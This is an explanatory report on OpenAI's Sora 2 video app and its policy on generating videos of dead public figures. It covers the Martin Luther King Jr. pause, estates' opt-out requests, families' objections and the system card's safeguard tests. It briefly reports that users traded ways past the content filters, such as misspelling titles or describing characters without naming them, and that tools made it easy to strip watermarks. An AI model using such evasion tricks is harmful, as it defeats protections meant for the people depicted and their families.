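# OpenAI's Sora 2, Videos of Dead Public Figures and the Martin Luther King Jr. Pause

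## How Sora 2 treated the living and the dead differently

In autumn 2025, users of OpenAI's video app Sora could make realistic clips of dead public figures, but in principle could depict living ones only with their consent. Families of the dead objected. On 16 October, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request and let representatives of other dead figures ask for exclusion. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that it was unclear whom the company would count as a public or historical figure.

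### The app and its cameos

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with synchronized dialogue and sound effects. *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the announcement, compared the first Sora model, from February 2024, to GPT-1, the earliest of OpenAI's GPT language models, and Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the generation on which ChatGPT launched. OpenAI opened the Sora app the same day, where users made short clips and scrolled through other people's in an endless feed like TikTok's.

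At first, the app worked only on iPhones in the United States and Canada, and only for people with an invitation; each new user could invite four friends, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora app is real but you'll need an invite*. Even so, Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI, announced on 8 October that the app had reached a million downloads in less than five days, faster than ChatGPT had. Engadget's *OpenAI's TikTok of AI slop hit one million downloads faster than ChatGPT* and MacRumors' *OpenAI's Sora AI Video App Hits 1 Million Downloads* (2025) both reported his figure, which may include downloads by people who had no invitation and so couldn't make videos.

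To make a clip, a user typed a description of a scene. The model returned ten seconds of video with speech, which the user could post to the feed or send to friends, and which others could "remix" by changing the prompt. Deni Ellis Béchard, who tested the app for Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?*, asked in a short prompt for a woman who looks like Monroe, riding a dragon and talking about how she would rather be a scientist. Sora 2 wrote her lines. Monroe died in 1962, and Béchard didn't need footage of her, a recording of her voice or anyone's permission to make the clip.

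Living users appeared in other people's videos through a separate feature, the cameo. To make one, a user recorded a short clip of their face and voice, following instructions meant to stop anyone from enrolling somebody else, and then chose who could use it. *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (Axios, 2025) reported that the app notified users when someone used their cameo and let them approve the use or delete the video. At the launch, OpenAI's presenters stressed that cameos were fully opt-in and that users could withdraw them at any time, according to VentureBeat. Users could decide who used their cameo but at first had almost no say over what those people did with it. OpenAI responded to complaints about this with new settings soon after launch, according to 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits*. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters".

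An opt-in rule bars any use of a person's likeness until that person consents, while an opt-out rule allows it until someone with the right to object does so. OpenAI applied opt-in to the faces of living people and opt-out to copyrighted material, which users could generate until the owner asked for removal. As Android Authority pointed out, a dead person cannot record a cameo. A consistent opt-in rule would therefore have kept the dead out of Sora unless their heirs could consent for them, and OpenAI had no procedure for that at launch.

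### The safeguards in the system card

OpenAI described its precautions in the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a document that sets out the model's risks and the measures against them. First, before any video was generated, classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories, checked the text of the prompt and any image that came with it. If they flagged a breach of policy, Sora 2 did not generate the video.

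A second set of checks ran on the finished video, in case a prompt had slipped past the first. Automated systems scanned the frames, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. They included classifiers for child sexual abuse material and what OpenAI called a "safety-focused reasoning monitor", a separate model that takes in several kinds of media and was trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. Checking the video as well as the prompt is useful for likenesses, because a prompt that describes a man's clothes, voice and pulpit without naming him might pass a text filter, while the frames would plainly show who he was.

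But a monitor of this kind can only enforce the policy it has. If the policy allows clips of King, recognising him in the frames is no reason to block one.

The remaining measures concerned provenance, or where a video came from. Downloaded videos carried a visible moving watermark. Every file also contained C2PA metadata, a signed record of origin in a format used across much of the industry, and OpenAI kept internal tools for tracing a clip back to Sora. These measures help viewers who might otherwise mistake a fake for real footage, at least while the watermark stays on. Tangermann reports in *People Are Using OpenAI’s Sora to Mock the Dead* that several tools soon made it trivially easy to remove. The measures do nothing about consent, and they don't help a daughter who receives a clip of her dead father and already knows it is fake.

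### "Historical figures"

In the card, OpenAI made two commitments on likeness that look comprehensive. The app would not turn a typed prompt into a video of a public figure, and it would block any video with "real people" in it unless they were users who had consented through a cameo. The card also summarised usage policies that forbade using another person's likeness without permission. In a companion post, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the company said more cautiously that it would "take measures to block depictions of public figures".

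Within days, the technology magazine PCMag asked OpenAI about the dead celebrities appearing in the feed. A representative replied that the company had no comment to add, "but we do allow the generation of historical figures". Slashdot's *Sora's Controls Don't Block All Deepfakes or Copyright Infringements* quoted the exchange, and Tangermann presented it alongside the promise to block public figures.

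Read literally, the two statements conflict, because King was a real person and a public figure who had not consented through a cameo. They are consistent only if "public figures" and "real people" meant living ones, and OpenAI did not write that in the card. The card includes nothing about deceased people, historical figures, or estates.

OpenAI may have decided before launch to exempt the dead and left the decision out of its safety documents. Or its filters may simply have covered only living celebrities, and the company may have defended the result as a policy once reporters asked. The published record does not settle which happened. One point in favour of a deliberate choice is that a spokesperson gave Axios a reason for it, citing "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict historical figures. That is a serious argument, since satire, drama and teaching all invent words for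 dead people. It would carry more weight if OpenAI had made it in the system card, alongside the other risks it had weighed, and not a week later in reply to complaints from Robin Williams's daughter and others.

Reporters found no published OpenAI definition of a historical figure. The spokesperson added that representatives of the "recently deceased" could ask OpenAI not to use a likeness, but the company did not explain that term either, as Axios noted in *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). In practice, the exemption covered people from Albert Einstein, who died in 1955, to Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018.

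The block on living people also failed at times. One viral clip showed Michael Jackson taking a selfie with the actor Bryan Cranston in his role from *Breaking Bad*, although Cranston had not opted in, according to No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints*. Under the policy as OpenAI described it, the safeguards should have blocked Cranston's likeness but not Jackson's, because Jackson is dead.

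In March 2026, five months after the King pause, OpenAI published a revised version of its launch-day post, *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The revision repeated the promise about public figures and again left out the dead. Sora stopped being available on 26 April.

### What the evaluation measured

The system card also includes test results for the safeguards. OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts, which testers had written to draw out forbidden content, and sorted them by use and policy area. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which tries to satisfy every request, to produce outputs for testing the safeguards. After grading those outputs, OpenAI measured the share of unsafe outputs that the safeguards blocked ("not_unsafe") and the share of harmless outputs that they let through ("not_overrefuse"). The second measure matters because a filter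 that blocked everything would score perfectly on the first.

| Category | Unsafe outputs: share blocked | Unsafe outputs missed per 1,000 | Harmless outputs: share let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no likeness | 96.04% | 40 | 96.20% |
| Sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 16 | 97.60% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 3 | 94.60% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 49 | 97.00% |
| Political persuasion in breach of policy | 95.52% | 45 | 98.67% |
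| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 32 | 99.11% |

Extremism and hate is the category in the table closest to racist clips of a civil rights leader. The safeguards blocked 96.82% of the unsafe outputs in that category and missed about 32 in every 1,000.

The figure describes a test set that OpenAI assembled, not the proportion of Sora videos that were hateful or the proportion of hateful attempts that succeeded in the app. Real users write different prompts, and some learn from each other what gets through. The results also cover only the checks "at output", after generation. In the app, the prompt filter would have stopped some attempts earlier, so the combined miss rate could have been lower. The number of hateful clips that get through also depends on how many people try to make them. If, for illustration, one video in 1,000 were hateful and the output checks performed exactly as in the test,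 a million generated videos would include 1,000 hateful ones. About 32 of those would get through, and the checks would wrongly stop roughly 8,900 harmless videos. If one in 100 were hateful, about 318 would get through. OpenAI published neither the true proportion nor the number of test prompts in each category, so readers cannot estimate how often hateful videos get through in the app or calculate the test's margin of error.

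A more basic problem for the dead is that the table's only category involving a likeness is sexual content. OpenAI had outside testers probe its likeness policies more widely, but it published no figure from those tests. A clip of a dead man stumbling through a speech or soiling himself is demeaning without being sexual, and it isn't necessarily hate speech under anyone's policy. If OpenAI permitted such a clip, letting it through would not count as a miss, and blocking it would presumably count as an error on the second metric. The table could therefore have shown perfect scores in every row while the feed was full of the videos the families objected to.

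### Altman's promise to rightsholders

While OpenAI was defending its rule on historical figures, it was backing away from another opt-out rule, for copyrighted characters. Users had filled the feed with SpongeBob, Pikachu and the cast of *South Park*, and lawyers criticized the idea that studios had to object first. "That's not how copyright works," Jason Bloom, an intellectual property litigator at Haynes Boone, told CNBC. Talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, Cartoon Brew reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded in a blog post on Friday 3 October.

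In *Sora update #1*, Altman announced two changes. OpenAI would soon give rightsholders "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the opt-in for likeness, and let them specify how users could use their characters, "including not at all". It would also try sharing revenue with rightsholders who allowed their characters to be used. Altman warned that some generations that should be blocked would still get through.

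Some readers took this to cover people too. Michigan Public (2025), carrying an NPR report, described the change as letting rights holders opt into the depiction of their likenesses. That reading is understandable, since Altman did not define "rightsholders" and an heir who controls a dead actor's image under state law holds rights in an ordinary sense.

The text gives little support for it, though. Altman offered control over characters to copyright owners such as film and television studios, as Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025) reported. Copyright protects creative works such as SpongeBob but not a person's face, which is why claims over a dead person's image rest mainly on a separate body of state law. Altman mentioned likeness only as a comparison, saying that Sora already had an opt-in model for it. That was true for people who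 could record a cameo, but he wrote nothing about people who could not.

OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence against the broader reading, that the post moved the dead to opt-in. Under an opt-in rule, estates would not have needed to request anything. Yet by 8 October the company's spokesperson had told Axios that representatives of the recently deceased could ask it to stop using a likeness, which is an opt-out. A studio was to decide before anyone generated its characters, while a family had to find the clips and then object.

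## What users made and how the families responded

In October 2025, videos of dead public figures spread from Sora to TikTok, X and Threads, so a family trying to track them had to watch several sites.

### The clips

Some clips were merely silly. Michigan Public described one in which the children's television host Fred Rogers welcomes the rapper Tupac Shakur to his neighborhood. UATL (2025) reported another in which Prince arm-wrestles John F. Kennedy. The Star's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle* (2025), an AFP story, described Queen Elizabeth II gushing over cheese puffs and Pope John Paul II trying to skateboard. The joke in each is that the person is out of place, and viewers can laugh without thinking less of them.

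Other clips ridiculed the dead or showed them being attacked. Tangermann came across many in which wrestlers knock down the physicist Stephen Hawking, who used a wheelchair, or a cage fighter punches him bloody. He also found Rogers swearing at a film crew and Elvis Presley collapsing on stage, apparently in mockery of his last performance. *How OpenAI videos of dead celebrities are leaving their families horrified*, a Washington Post report by Hunter and Drew Harwell, described Malcolm X making crude jokes and talking about defecating on himself.

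A few users restaged or changed a public figure's death. The basketball player Kobe Bryant died with his daughter in a helicopter crash in 2020, and one clip showed him aboard a helicopter, according to People of Color in Tech (2025). Steve Irwin, the Australian zookeeper, died in 2006 after a stingray struck him. Smith (2025), in *Zelda Williams says ‘stop sending me AI videos of Dad’*, mentioned videos of him tackling the stingray, and Nusca, in a Fortune newsletter, described him stabbing it with its own barb. Any filter would have difficulty catching the Bryant clip, because a man sitting in a helicopter is not violent and the cruelty depends on knowing how he died.

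In the worst documented example, a racist clip, King makes monkey noises while delivering "I Have a Dream". The Post reported the clip, and Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* repeated the report. A working hate-speech filter should have blocked it, whatever OpenAI's rule on historical figures was.

These kinds overlap, and at least one clip fits none of them well. People of Color in Tech also mentioned fake police body-camera footage of the singer Whitney Houston looking intoxicated. The clip as described is not absurd, and it imitates a type of recording that viewers are used to treating as evidence.

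### How much the examples can show

All of these examples come from journalists sampling their feeds. They were looking for striking cases and did not report how many clips they scrolled past, so the examples show that each kind of clip existed but not how common each kind was.

*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a systematic study. The researchers collected user comments from Sora videos that had at least ten, ignoring very short comments, and stopped when new material produced no new themes. Two team members then coded the 254 comments, from 41 videos, by theme. The design suits their question of how users argue about realism, authorship and rules. It can't show what proportion of Sora's videos mocked the dead, because the team selected videos by their number of comments and coded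 the comments rather than the videos.

Some users objected to what others had made. "This ain't how you respect the deceased," one commenter wrote, and another thought it wrong to make people say things they never said. Other commenters shared ways around the filters, such as misspelling a programme's title or describing a cartoon character without naming her. Users should not have needed these tricks to generate Stephen Hawking, because OpenAI's rule allowed videos of dead public figures.

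It is also uncertain how many of the clips came from Sora. Hunter attributed the Malcolm X videos to Sora 2, and Engadget, relying on the Post, did the same for the King videos. The attribution is less certain for clips of Robin Williams, the comedian and actor whose daughter's protest drew the most attention. PetaPixel's *Robin Williams’ Daughter Condemns Sora 2 AI Videos of Her Late Father* (2025) said only that clips of him on TikTok, including fabricated advertisements and awards-show scenes, "appear to have been made" with the tool. Michigan Public, however, listed videos of him talking on a park bench among the things people had made with Sora 2. OpenAI's internal tracing tools might establish a given clip's origin, but reporters don't have them.

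### Zelda Williams's plea

Zelda Williams, an actor and film director, was 25 when her father, Robin Williams, died in August 2014. On 6 October 2025, six days after Sora 2's release, she used an Instagram story to ask people to stop sending her AI videos of him. She told them to stop believing that she wanted to see such videos or would come to understand them. She wrote that she could deal with trolls, because she had "seen way worse" and would restrict their accounts, but she asked anyone with any decency to stop inflicting the videos on her father, on her and on everyone else. She said they were a waste of time and energy and not what her father would have wanted.

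Axios presented Zelda Williams's statement as a family member urging OpenAI to restrict deepfakes. The text, reproduced at length in Mouriquand's *Robin Williams’ daughter Zelda Williams on AI deepfakes of her father*, doesn't mention OpenAI or Sora. Williams was writing to the people who sent her clips and the people who made them. Silberling's *You can’t libel the dead* (2025) called the timing "probably not a coincidence". It is reasonable to infer from the timing that the release of Sora 2 prompted her, though she had already been objecting to AI copies of her father for two years.

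In the rest of the post, she said it was maddening to watch real people's legacies shrink to "this vaguely looks and sounds like them so that's enough". She said the makers were producing "over-processed hotdogs out of the lives of human beings" and hoping strangers would give them a thumbs up. She also rejected the idea that AI was the future, because she thought it only recycled the past, and did so badly.

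Sora clips of Robin Williams differ from impressions, which he did brilliantly himself, though both rely on a partial likeness. An impression is openly the work of the person performing it, who can do it well or badly. In a Sora clip, the only visible performer is Williams, who appears to give a performance he never gave. Zelda Williams's complaint about quality may not last, because the models will improve, but even a perfect copy would show her father performing someone else's material.

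She had made a related argument in October 2023, during a strike in which the actors' union SAG-AFTRA sought protection against AI. Futurism quoted her as saying that she was not "an impartial voice" in that fight. She wrote that she had watched people try for years to train models to recreate "actors who cannot consent, like Dad", and had already heard AI used to make his voice say whatever people wanted. She found this personally disturbing but thought the consequences went far beyond her own feelings. She called the recreations "a poor facsimile of greater people" at their best and compared them to Frankenstein's monster at their worst. By 2025, fans were sending such recreations directly to her.

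### The other daughters

Kelly Carlin-McCall, the daughter of the comedian George Carlin, wrote on Bluesky that she was receiving daily emails about AI videos of her father. "We are doing our best to combat it, but it's overwhelming, and depressing," she said. Her objection applies most directly to the opt-out, which assumed that a family could keep up with the videos. Adam Streisand, a lawyer who has represented celebrity estates, had a similar worry about the courts. In a remark to NBC News that Tangermann quoted, he doubted that a judicial process run by human beings could ever win such a game of "whack-a-mole".

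Ilyasah Shabazz did not want to look at the videos of her father, Malcolm X, according to Hunter. People of Color in Tech reported that she called it "deeply disrespectful and hurtful" to see his image used so carelessly when he had dedicated his life to truth. She asked users to stop. She went further than Williams by questioning the developers, who in her view were not showing the "morality, conscience, and care" that they would want for their own families. She was also defending what her father means to the public. A clip of Malcolm X wrestling King turns two political leaders into a novelty act, whether or not she sees it.

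Bernice King's first statement was much shorter. Responding to Williams, she wrote, "I concur concerning my father. Please stop." Tangermann said she tweeted it, Engadget said she posted it on Threads, and People of Color in Tech said Instagram. She may well have posted it in more than one place. She added no argument of her own and made no demand of OpenAI at that point. The request from her father's estate came later.

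### Four different harms

The relatives and their supporters were alleging several harms at once, and a given clip may do one without the others.

Distress to relatives has the most direct evidence because relatives described it themselves. Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, said that suddenly receiving videos of a dead family member "is traumatizing", according to Hürriyet Daily News's version of the AFP story. Kind clips can cause this distress as easily as cruel ones. But the clip, or news of it, has to reach the family, so Williams's request to senders made sense even though it didn't affect the tools used to make the clips.

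Damage to reputation is harder to show. Hardly anyone will believe that Hawking fought professional wrestlers, so if those clips lower his standing, they do it through ridicule. The Houston footage is more dangerous because people could believe it. None of the published evidence measures whether public opinion of any of these people changed.

People outside the families worried about false history. Michigan Public mentioned videos in which King changes the words of his "I Have a Dream" speech, and a convincing one would mislead a student far more than clips of him making monkey noises. In the study by Shen and colleagues, several commenters admitted briefly mistaking a Sora video for real footage, and others expected older relatives to be fooled, although the study doesn't link those remarks to clips of dead people. De Saint Laurent worried less that people would believe fakes than that they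 would stop trusting real news. Free Malaysia Today, which also ran the AFP story, gave an example where this matters. AFP's fact-checkers found AI clips of the film director Rob Reiner spreading online after his alleged murder in December 2025.

Loss of control is the broadest complaint, because it applies to every clip made without permission, including accurate and flattering ones. OpenAI partly conceded the point when a spokesperson told NBC News that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over how others use their likeness, as Tangermann reported, but the app continued to allow videos of dead people by default.

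Android Authority's *From Stephen Hawking to Michael Jackson* (2025) listed Abraham Lincoln among the people mocked. Nobody alive mourns him, so the distress argument hardly applies. The risk of false history doesn't fade with time in the same way, and may grow as fewer people remember what really happened.

### Tribute, parody and comment

Hürriyet Daily News reported that the clips amused some users and that some of the content passed as parody. PC Gamer called the Robin Williams videos "tributes" in its headline, though the article dismissed them as a bad joke. The best evidence that some senders meant well is a post by his daughter, Zelda Williams, who told people to stop believing that she would want to see the videos and addressed trolls separately.

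I think parody has a stronger claim to be allowed than tribute when the dead person isn't its target. In one clip Tangermann found, Albert Einstein talks about a pink designer handbag and says it costs perhaps ten dollars to make. The clip mocks luxury brands, and it uses Einstein because audiences associate him with seeing through appearances. Nusca's example of Shakur living in Cuba plays on an old rumour that he faked his death. A ban broad enough to satisfy every family would remove the handbag sketch as well as the videos of beatings.

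This defence works well against the charge of disrespect, at least for the gentler clips, but it doesn't answer Williams, who objected to the loving ones too. Well-meant videos can also be badly received. InsideHook's *Unfortunately, People Are Still Using AI to Resurrect Dead Celebrities* pointed to the backlash against the singer Rod Stewart over an AI video of Ozzy Osbourne taking selfies in heaven with other dead musicians. It is also difficult to say what the Hawking clips were a comment on. Futurism observed that he had warned about the risks of AI, which makes the clips ironic, but there is little sign that their makers intended the irony.

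### The Williams family in 2026

AI copies of Robin Williams persisted after Sora closed in April 2026. That August, his children Zak, Zelda and Cody reopened his official Instagram account, where the last post had been a birthday message to Zelda in July 2014. In a joint statement quoted by ABC News' *Why Robin Williams' kids revived his Instagram account* (2026), they said they wanted "a safe, trusted place" for stories, photos and videos that authentically reflected his legacy.

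Zelda Williams wrote that offering authentic clips was one of the best ways the family had found to "fight back against rampant AI abuse of his voice and likeness", though she admitted that it was a little strange. She also recognised that seeing the account active again might be "triggering" for some fans, according to Country News. An official archive gives people somewhere to check, though it can't remove fakes. It also doesn't require the family to find and report every copy, the task that had overwhelmed Carlin-McCall. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had warned in the AFP story that limits on one platform would not apply to others.

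Zelda Williams objected again on 21 September 2026, after someone circulated what purported to be a private video of her father, Robin Williams, talking about conspiracies. She wrote that it was "clearly AI" and that anyone who believed it must have watched his films on mute, because the voice was "robotic and terrible". Martinez reports in *Robin Williams' Daughter Zelda Calls Out Another AI Video of Actor* that she posted the statement on X, while Tech Times UK reports in *Robin Williams' Daughter Slams Late Actor's AI Video* (2026) that she posted it on Instagram. She didn't say which tool made the video, and nothing connects it to Sora.

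She thought the makers of the clips she had described in 2025 mostly wanted laughs or approval. Whoever made this one wanted to use her father's authority to support an argument, and she asked who was manipulating the public if a person needed a dead man to make their case more convincing. Donaldson (2026), in *Stop Making AI Videos of Robin Williams!*, added that Williams had said explicitly while alive that he did not want such treatment. On 6 October, exactly a year after his daughter's first plea, IBTimes UK's *Robin Williams' Inner Circle Recalls His Painful Final Moments* (2026) reported that the family was still opposing misleading AI videos of him.

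## The King pause and the opt-out for estates

OpenAI changed its rule on dead public figures twice in October 2025, both times after families complained. On 8 October it let some estates ask for a person's likeness to be excluded. On 16 October it stopped users from generating videos of King and invited exclusion requests from estates in general.

### "Recently deceased"

In Sora's first days, OpenAI told PCMag only that it allowed the generation of historical figures. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* reported that the company expanded on this to PCMag on Wednesday 8 October. OpenAI still cited free speech interests but added that public figures and their families should "ultimately have control" over the use of their likeness. Representatives of the "recently deceased" could now ask it to keep a likeness out of Sora cameos.

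The offer did not define "recently", so it was unclear which families could use it. Robin Williams died in 2014, George Carlin in 2008, King in 1968 and Malcolm X in 1965. A ten-year limit would have excluded all four, and a twenty-year limit would have included only Williams and Carlin. According to International Business Times UK, Sora was already refusing prompts for Michael Jackson, who died in 2009. That might suggest OpenAI read "recently" broadly, but the article doesn't establish whether Jackson's estate had made a request or OpenAI had some other reason to block him.

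### The pause

Bernice King had addressed her public plea of 7 October to the people making and sending the clips. She also contacted OpenAI on behalf of King, Inc., according to CBS News' *OpenAI blocks Sora 2 users from using MLK Jr.'s likeness*. A lawyer and minister, she is Martin Luther King Jr.'s youngest child and runs the King Center, the nonprofit her mother founded after his assassination.

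She had help that few other families could get. The nonprofit Operation HOPE announced that its AI Ethics Council had served as a "bridge" between the estate and OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-chaired that council with John Hope Bryant. The estate's success is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would have treated a family it didn't know.

Late on Thursday 16 October, US time, OpenAI and King, Inc. published a joint statement on X. TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reproduced most of it. OpenAI had paused generations depicting King at the estate's request "as it strengthens guardrails for historical figures". Authorized representatives or estate owners could ask OpenAI not to use other people's likenesses in Sora cameos. OpenAI left out the word "recently", which it had used when describing this option before.

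OpenAI conceded that the depictions of King were disrespectful, and its offer, as worded, let the estate of anyone, however long dead, ask to opt out. But the company attributed the clips to "some users" without mentioning that its own rule had allowed those users to generate videos of King. It also did not explain how the racist clips had got past its hate-speech filters.

OpenAI called the suspension a pause, and Engadget inferred from that wording, in *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. following a request*, that the company meant to bring King back once the guardrails were ready. OpenAI didn't describe the guardrails, so nobody outside the company could tell when that would be. They could have been a better filter for racist speech or a rule against inventing speech for real orators, and those would have produced very different apps. Graves (2025), in *OpenAI Announces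 New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, reported that the company was "rolling out" new guardrails, but the only concrete measures in the statement were the pause and the opt-out offered to estates.

OpenAI does not appear to have later specified the guardrails or announced an end to the pause. In December, Berkeley professor Hany Farid told AFP, in a story carried by The Star, that the company had "(mostly)" stopped the creation of King videos. His remark suggests that the block was still in force two months later and that some clips got through. The pause probably lasted until the app closed.

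In the same AFP story, an OpenAI spokesman again used the phrase "recently deceased" to describe the figures whose representatives could ask to opt out. He may have been reusing the text of 8 October. If he meant "recently", OpenAI had narrowed its offer without announcing the change.

### Bernice King on free speech

Bernice King answered the free speech argument in a post on X, writing that many of the clips "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, reported that she also said her father was never an elected official and that his image is not in the public domain. The force of these two points about rights depends on state law.

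The remark about foolishness is doubtful as constitutional law, because speech doesn't lose its protection by being foolish. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a private company is probably free to refuse any video it likes, as the law journal note *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* explains. When OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests", it was appealing to the value of letting people depict the past, not to the Constitution. King was replying that many clips of her father had none of that value, and she was surely right about the monkey noises. But the pause covered all clips of him, not just many, including any that a teacher might have made to explain the Montgomery bus boycott.

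OpenAI's treatment of living people also weakens its appeal to free speech. Satire arguably matters most when its target still holds power, yet the company blocked videos of living politicians unless they opted in, and let anyone make videos of dead ones. It had good reasons to be stricter about the living, since a fake video of a candidate can mislead voters. But those reasons concern the harm a video may do, and don't make a video of a dead politician more valuable as speech than one of a living politician.

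### The request, step by step

An estate that wanted to use the offer needed to know several practical things, and OpenAI's public statements covered few of them.

| Step | What OpenAI stated | What it left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | "Authorized representatives or estate owners" | What happens if heirs disagree, or if there is no estate |
| Whose likeness | The "recently deceased" on 8 October; no time limit on 16 October; the "recently deceased" again in December | Which version applied, and what "recently" meant |
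| How to ask | Nothing | Where to send a request, how soon OpenAI would answer, and whether a family could appeal |
| What proof to give | Nothing | Which documents would establish authority |
| What OpenAI blocks | Use of the likeness "in Sora cameos" | Whether this covered text prompts, voices and lookalikes |
| Existing clips on Sora | Nothing in the joint statement | Whether OpenAI would remove them |
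| Copies on other sites | Nothing | Whether OpenAI would help to trace them |

An anonymous executive at a Hollywood agency told The Hollywood Reporter that OpenAI had no formal process for opting out and that attempts had been "slow and cumbersome". The A.V. Club repeated the remark in its report on the pause, *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora*. The executive was presumably thinking of living clients, but a family without an agency's lawyers and contacts at OpenAI is unlikely to have found opting out easier.

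But requests could succeed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote that it had stopped unauthorised uses on behalf of the families of "high-profile deceased persons". The firm has an interest in advertising its results, and families who can hire such a firm are not typical.

OpenAI almost certainly meant the word "cameos" in its offer to cover any Sora video. It had paused "generations" of King rather than cameos, and both Engadget and CBS News paraphrased the offer as covering Sora videos in general. Read literally, though, the offer gave estates nothing, because cameos were recordings that living users made of themselves, and the clips of King came from text prompts. OpenAI used the same phrase on 8 and 16 October, and a careful lawyer would have wanted a written promise that covered prompts describing a person without naming them.

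Accounts differ on what happened to the King clips already in the app. OpenAI and King, Inc. wrote only about generating new ones. *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, an NPR story carried by MPR News, reported the following week that OpenAI had agreed to take down fake videos of King. OpenAI may have promised this privately. Or NPR, whose earlier report on The Public's Radio mentioned only a block on new videos, may have mistakenly described that block as a removal of old ones.

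Copies on other sites were outside OpenAI's control. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reported that someone posted a fake video of King swearing during "I Have a Dream" directly beneath the company's statement on X. OpenAI could at least have run its internal tracing tools for families who wanted to know where such clips came from, but it does not appear to have offered this.

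Sora's general complaint tools were a poor substitute. By March 2026, OpenAI let users report any video for abuse and promised to honour takedown requests from creators who believed an output infringed their work. A daughter could presumably have reported videos of her dead parent, but only one at a time. OpenAI also let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they attested that the people shown had consented, but it did not say who could consent for a dead relative.

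### Who does the work

Mishcon de Reya called the opt-out "deeply flawed" because it puts a significant burden on families. The size of that burden depends on what a request achieves. If families must report every clip, they have to keep looking for new ones. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the national executive director of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material, according to MPR News. If one request blocks all videos of a person, as the King pause was meant to, the family has to write only once to each company. But the family must first learn that the app exists and that it can make a request, and by then strangers may have made thousands of clips.

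Kristelia García, a professor of intellectual property law at Georgetown, told NPR in a comment carried by The Public's Radio that the patchwork of state laws might leave OpenAI "little legal downside to just letting things ride unless and until someone complains".

The opt-out does even less for people who have no one to represent them. No Film School noted that it was unclear what protected public figures with no surviving family or estate. Probably only the ordinary content filters did. King has a corporation to guard his image, but a lesser-known campaigner of the same period may have no one to request an opt-out, and OpenAI's rule let any user make videos of that person.

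Defenders of the opt-out can reply that requiring prior consent would be worse. Nobody could consent for Abraham Lincoln, so videos of him would disappear from the app. Living heirs could block historical and satirical videos. The Star described a clip of Saddam Hussein strutting into a wrestling ring with a gun, and few people would want his relatives to decide whether anyone may mock him.

This is a strong argument against requiring consent for all of the dead, but it defends OpenAI's rule less well, because an opt-out gives heirs the same veto once they request it. Under the 16 October wording, a dictator's estate could have made a request just as King's did. OpenAI announced no exception for satire, scholarship or public importance.

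OpenAI could have required consent to depict anyone who died in, say, the past 30 years and allowed depictions of people who died earlier. This would have protected most mourners by default and kept most of history available. Alternatively, it could have allowed every historical figure but barred certain treatments, such as racist caricature or realistic footage of invented speeches. This rule would also protect people without estates, but it would be harder to enforce because somebody has to decide what counts as caricature and the filters will sometimes get it wrong. OpenAI may have preferred to block names because that is simpler.

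### The promise to living performers

On 20 October, four days after the King statement, OpenAI made a firmer commitment to living people in a joint statement with Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association. Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reposts the statement. OpenAI "expressed regret" that Sora had generated Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent, and said it had strengthened its guardrails. It promised performers, and everyone else, the right to decide whether anyone could simulate them and in what way, and it committed to responding "expeditiously" to complaints.

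Unlike Cranston, King's estate got no expression of regret and no promise of a quick answer to later complaints. This is because OpenAI's policy had required Cranston's consent from the start, so the company could call his appearance unintentional and apologise for it. The policy had allowed King's appearance, so to apologise for that, OpenAI would have had to admit that the policy was wrong.

Sean Astin, the president of SAG-AFTRA, called opt-in protocols "the only way to do business". Neither he nor the other signatories mentioned performers who had died. A dead performer such as Robin Williams can't exercise a right to determine his own simulation, and the signatories didn't extend that right to his heirs.

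Sora users could still generate videos of dead celebrities after this agreement, No Film School reported, citing Newsweek. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review note, also describes OpenAI as continuing to allow celebrities as long as they were dead. OpenAI did restrict some people besides King, including Michael Jackson and Fred Rogers, according to *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), an AP story carried by OPB. The story reported that OpenAI had acted only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union. OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of excluded people, so outsiders could find out who was excluded only by trying a prompt.

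### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, one day after it updated the app's safety page. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and put its staff and computing power to other uses. Sora was using a great deal of computing power, and downloads had fallen 45% by January. The closure also ended a deal under which Disney was to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. None of the reasons OpenAI gave concerned likenesses, so there is little basis for counting the closure as a victory for the families.

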